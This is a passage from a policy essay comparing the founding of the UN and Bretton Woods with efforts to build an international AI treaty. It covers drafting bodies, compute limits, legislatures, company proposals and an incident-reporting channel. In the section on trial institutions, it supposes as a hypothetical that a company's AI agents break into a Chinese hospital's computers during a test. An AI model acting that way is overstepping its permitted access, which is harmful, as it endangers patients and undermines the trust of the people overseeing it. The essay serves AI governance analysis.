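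In the 1940s, too, the United States was willing to be bound only within limits. It joined a Security Council where it had a veto and a Fund where it had about 28 percent of the votes. An AI institution would probably have to offer the United States something similar. Forethought's draft treaty gives it 52 percent of the votes, on the assumption that it would not accept less.

Drafting can be useful despite Trump's opposition. Roosevelt dismissed the idea of a world organization in 1941, and the State Department began designing one a year before he supported it, though the department had his permission to plan.

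### Few official drafters

Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that the State Department's subcommittee on international organization met 45 times in nine months before it sent Roosevelt a draft. No great power has announced a comparable group for AI. One could exist in secret, as most of the State Department's committees did.

The closest equivalents are government institutes that test models and write technical standards. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the American institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. In the 1940s the United States had both the power and most of the staff. Britain now has the better-funded institute but cannot make the United States or China accept its standards.

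Governments have shown that they can write a treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, which promotes human rights and democracy, adopted one in 2024. Guey and colleagues class the Council among the bodies that admit only states sharing certain values, so it is an unlikely forum for an agreement that includes China.

Many people outside government are willing to help. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, urged their profession in September to begin work on regulation. Private experts had influence in 1942 because Welles put them on the committees, and there is little sign that officials are giving outside experts a similar role in planning an AI treaty.

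### Agreement that there is a problem

*The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026) contrasts the founding of the United Nations with the Geneva Dialogue, which Komaitis, an internet policy specialist, watched closely. He writes that governments in 1945 shared an imperfect conviction that they had to cooperate to survive. In 2026, most agreed that AI needed governing but not on the purpose of governing it. The United States and China attended the Dialogue but were reluctant to make collective commitments.

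Guey and colleagues give a rough measure of this disagreement. They scored each of fifteen instruments by adding up its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. The scores ran from −2 for the European Union's AI Act to +2 for WAICO. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because they had only a founding statement for WAICO and detailed legal texts for some of the others. But the results match what Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, about how differently rich and poor countries see the risks of AI. Dwan and Goldberg also discussed a recent setback in talks on a treaty to ban or limit autonomous weapons, a subject before the United Nations since 2013.

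The main governments agree on only one idea, human control of AI, which Xi, Bessent and Burnham have all endorsed. But they have no shared failure to learn from, whereas the planners of the 1940s had seen the League of Nations collapse and the Depression spread. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that deadly mistakes would recur until a catastrophe forced everyone to think again. He wants experts to work out now how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

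### Legislatures on the sidelines

Congress does not appear to have adopted anything like the Fulbright Resolution of 1943. The agreements with China have needed no vote because they create no binding obligations, and Trump also made the accord with the companies without a vote. In June, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress has passed neither. Representative Yassamin Ansari, also a Democrat, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

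The British government wants an international agreement before it introduces an AI law, while members of Parliament are pressing for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The history of trade suggests that passing domestic law first can work better, since the Geneva tariff cuts of 1947 rested on authority that the US Congress had already granted.

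### A subject that will not hold still

The planners of the Charter could spend more than two years on their drafts because a council and an assembly meant much the same in 1944 as in 1942. AI changes faster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train the leading models grew 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years, which is about 4.5-fold a year. If officials began drafting a limit equal to the largest training run of the day, and growth continued at that rate, the largest run three years later would be about ninety times the limit.

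Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though it is highly uncertain about the pace of progress. Burnham thinks that AI capable of building better models without human help has come much closer in recent months. The Manchester summit is planned for less than a year after his announcement.

Rules about who must report an incident, who may inspect a laboratory and how members vote would go out of date more slowly, because they do not depend on the size of the models. Drafters could start with those.

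### Companies that own the technology

The governments of the 1940s commanded the armies and issued the currencies they were bargaining over. Private companies build most of the advanced AI systems, so a government that signs an agreement also has to make its companies comply. A government can do this, if crudely. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update.

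Companies have also begun to propose rules. In November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published principles for legislation that include independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development. Later that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits would change as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

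People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Somebody would have to decide who runs the test and which text to use. Delegates at Bretton Woods distrusted quotas from a formula they were not allowed to see, and other developers may be wary of a measure that OpenAI chose.

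Komaitis criticizes the United Nations for treating companies, engineers and private groups as guests in Geneva. He prefers the model of the internet, where engineers wrote the standards. Companies do have knowledge that negotiators of an AI treaty would need. But internet engineers mostly wanted their networks to connect, whereas AI companies would be helping to set limits on their own products.

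### What would have to be prepared

#### A short statement of aims

The Atlantic Charter and the Moscow Declaration gave officials texts they could cite for years. Washington and Beijing came close to producing such a text in September, when they published matching sentences about a dialogue. They have not published matching sentences about human control, although their leaders reportedly agree on it.

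A short joint statement on human involvement would be easy to write but hard to interpret. If a system selects a hundred targets and an officer approves the list in one minute, a human has taken part but has probably decided very little. Liao fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations in this way. The statement could still be short, as long as officials began working on the meaning of "human involvement" soon afterward.

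#### A text that the strongest states agree on first

The governments have no text, but private authors have published several proposals:

- Forethought's draft treaty has nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would build AGI together and stop large training runs elsewhere. Other countries, including China, could buy shares.
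- Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a system for pausing the largest training runs by tracking and restricting chips.
- An expert group led from Beijing and Cambridge wrote the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which recommends a system centered on the United Nations. Its contributors include Alibaba and Tencent but none of the leading American AI companies.
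- Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

These drafts answer different questions, and the choice between them depends mostly on China. The Fund could operate without the Soviet Union because its members could stabilize their currencies among themselves. An agreement on testing standards could probably work without China in the same way, but a limit on dangerous development could not, because a country outside it would continue that development. A limit written by the United States and its allies might also seem unfair to China, as the Baruch Plan did to the Soviet Union. Hatz reports Boudreaux's conclusion that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

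#### Trial institutions on narrow tasks

The incident channel is the best candidate. Governments also have some experience with joint testing through an international network of AI safety institutes, which the United States helped launch in 2024.

If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, Beijing would want to hear quickly that it was an accident. Washington could tell Beijing only if the company had reported the break-in, and the White House accord assigns no public authority to receive such reports. California law and the EU's AI Act put binding duties on developers, but neither California nor the EU operates the channel to Beijing. The American and Chinese governments therefore need to define an incident, set a deadline for reporting it, and require their own companies to report.

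Sharing testing methods will be harder. Hatz describes Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. The more complex the technology, the more the two sides had to trust each other, because explaining a safety measure could give away secrets. Early exchanges might therefore go better if they covered simple topics, such as how to isolate a system during a test. As with UNRRA, even a well-prepared body could do little until governments let it act.

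#### The hardest question, named early

In 1944, the great powers put off until Yalta the question of whether they could vote on disputes involving them. The comparable question for AI is whether the United States and China would accept limits on their own most advanced systems, and who could check that they complied.

Bessent has avoided it by separating the rule on military decisions from the race for better AI, in which he says America must stay ahead. This makes the first agreements easier, but it also means that the governments have not publicly discussed how fast the most capable systems should advance, a subject that OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders have raised. In Geneva, delegates gave little attention to military uses or the power of large companies, according to Komaitis.

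Engineers could work on the technical part of the answer before politicians are ready. Al Ramiah and colleagues want chips that block oversized training runs, though they say some of these mechanisms cannot yet be used. If reliable verification existed, the United States and China would have less reason to argue over which must open its laboratories first, the kind of dispute that divided Baruch and Gromyko.

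#### Legislators inside the process

A treaty would need 67 votes if all 100 senators voted. The easier route, which Truman used for the Fund and the Bank, would still need a majority in each house. The legislators who have called most loudly for limits on AI in recent months, such as Ansari, are Democrats, while Trump is a Republican. An agreement he negotiated alone could face opposition from both sides, for doing too little or too much.

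Members of both parties could join the American delegation to the dialogue with China, as Vandenberg and Connally did in San Francisco. Congress could also start smaller by passing a version of Kelly's bills on human judgment in military decisions, which is also the subject of the Shenzhen understanding. That would give the understanding some basis in American law without a treaty and without waiting for Beijing.

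#### Real changes for smaller states

Governments can discuss AI at the Global Dialogue, but unlike the smaller states at San Francisco, they have no text to amend.

Many of them would probably ask for computing power, trained staff and economic opportunity. Delegates from developing countries raised them in Geneva, and Komaitis found that these subjects had little connection with the main discussion. China has built WAICO's stated purpose around them and offers membership without any test of political values. Guey and colleagues regard WAICO as the start of a second center of AI governance. If Western governments offer mainly rules while China offers access, poorer countries will have a good reason to prefer WAICO. The drafters of a safety agreement could let those countries write a chapter on development, much as delegates at San Francisco wrote most of the Charter's provisions on colonies.

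A few smaller states can ask for more because the great powers need them. Forethought counts the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea among the countries essential to the supply of advanced chips. Canada's food supplies gave it a similar advantage in the wartime negotiations over relief.

#### Easy amendment

According to van der Merwe and Hadshar, governments have amended the Charter only five times, always to make room for a larger membership. The Security Council also treats a permanent member's abstention as consent, although the Charter requires its concurring vote. Practices like this develop too slowly for AI.

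If a treaty limited training runs to 10^27 calculations, the figure in Forethought's draft, and better methods halved the calculations needed for a given ability every year, then three years later a developer could match a model trained at the limit with an eighth of the calculations. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want an expert panel to revise such figures regularly. They point to the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission can update the thresholds without the full approval of Parliament. Members would have to replace Forethought's treaty itself within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

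No body that includes both the United States and China has the power to revise limits on AI, and the two countries' leaders and legislatures may not want to give one that power, just as Congress kept the right to approve changes to the Fund's Articles. One compromise would be to fix the principles in the treaty and put the numerical limits in an annex that experts revise, while letting either country reject a revision. The drafters would have to decide whether the old limit stays in force after a rejection. If it did, a country that benefited from an outdated limit could keep it by objecting. If it expired, there would be no limit until both countries agreed on a new one.
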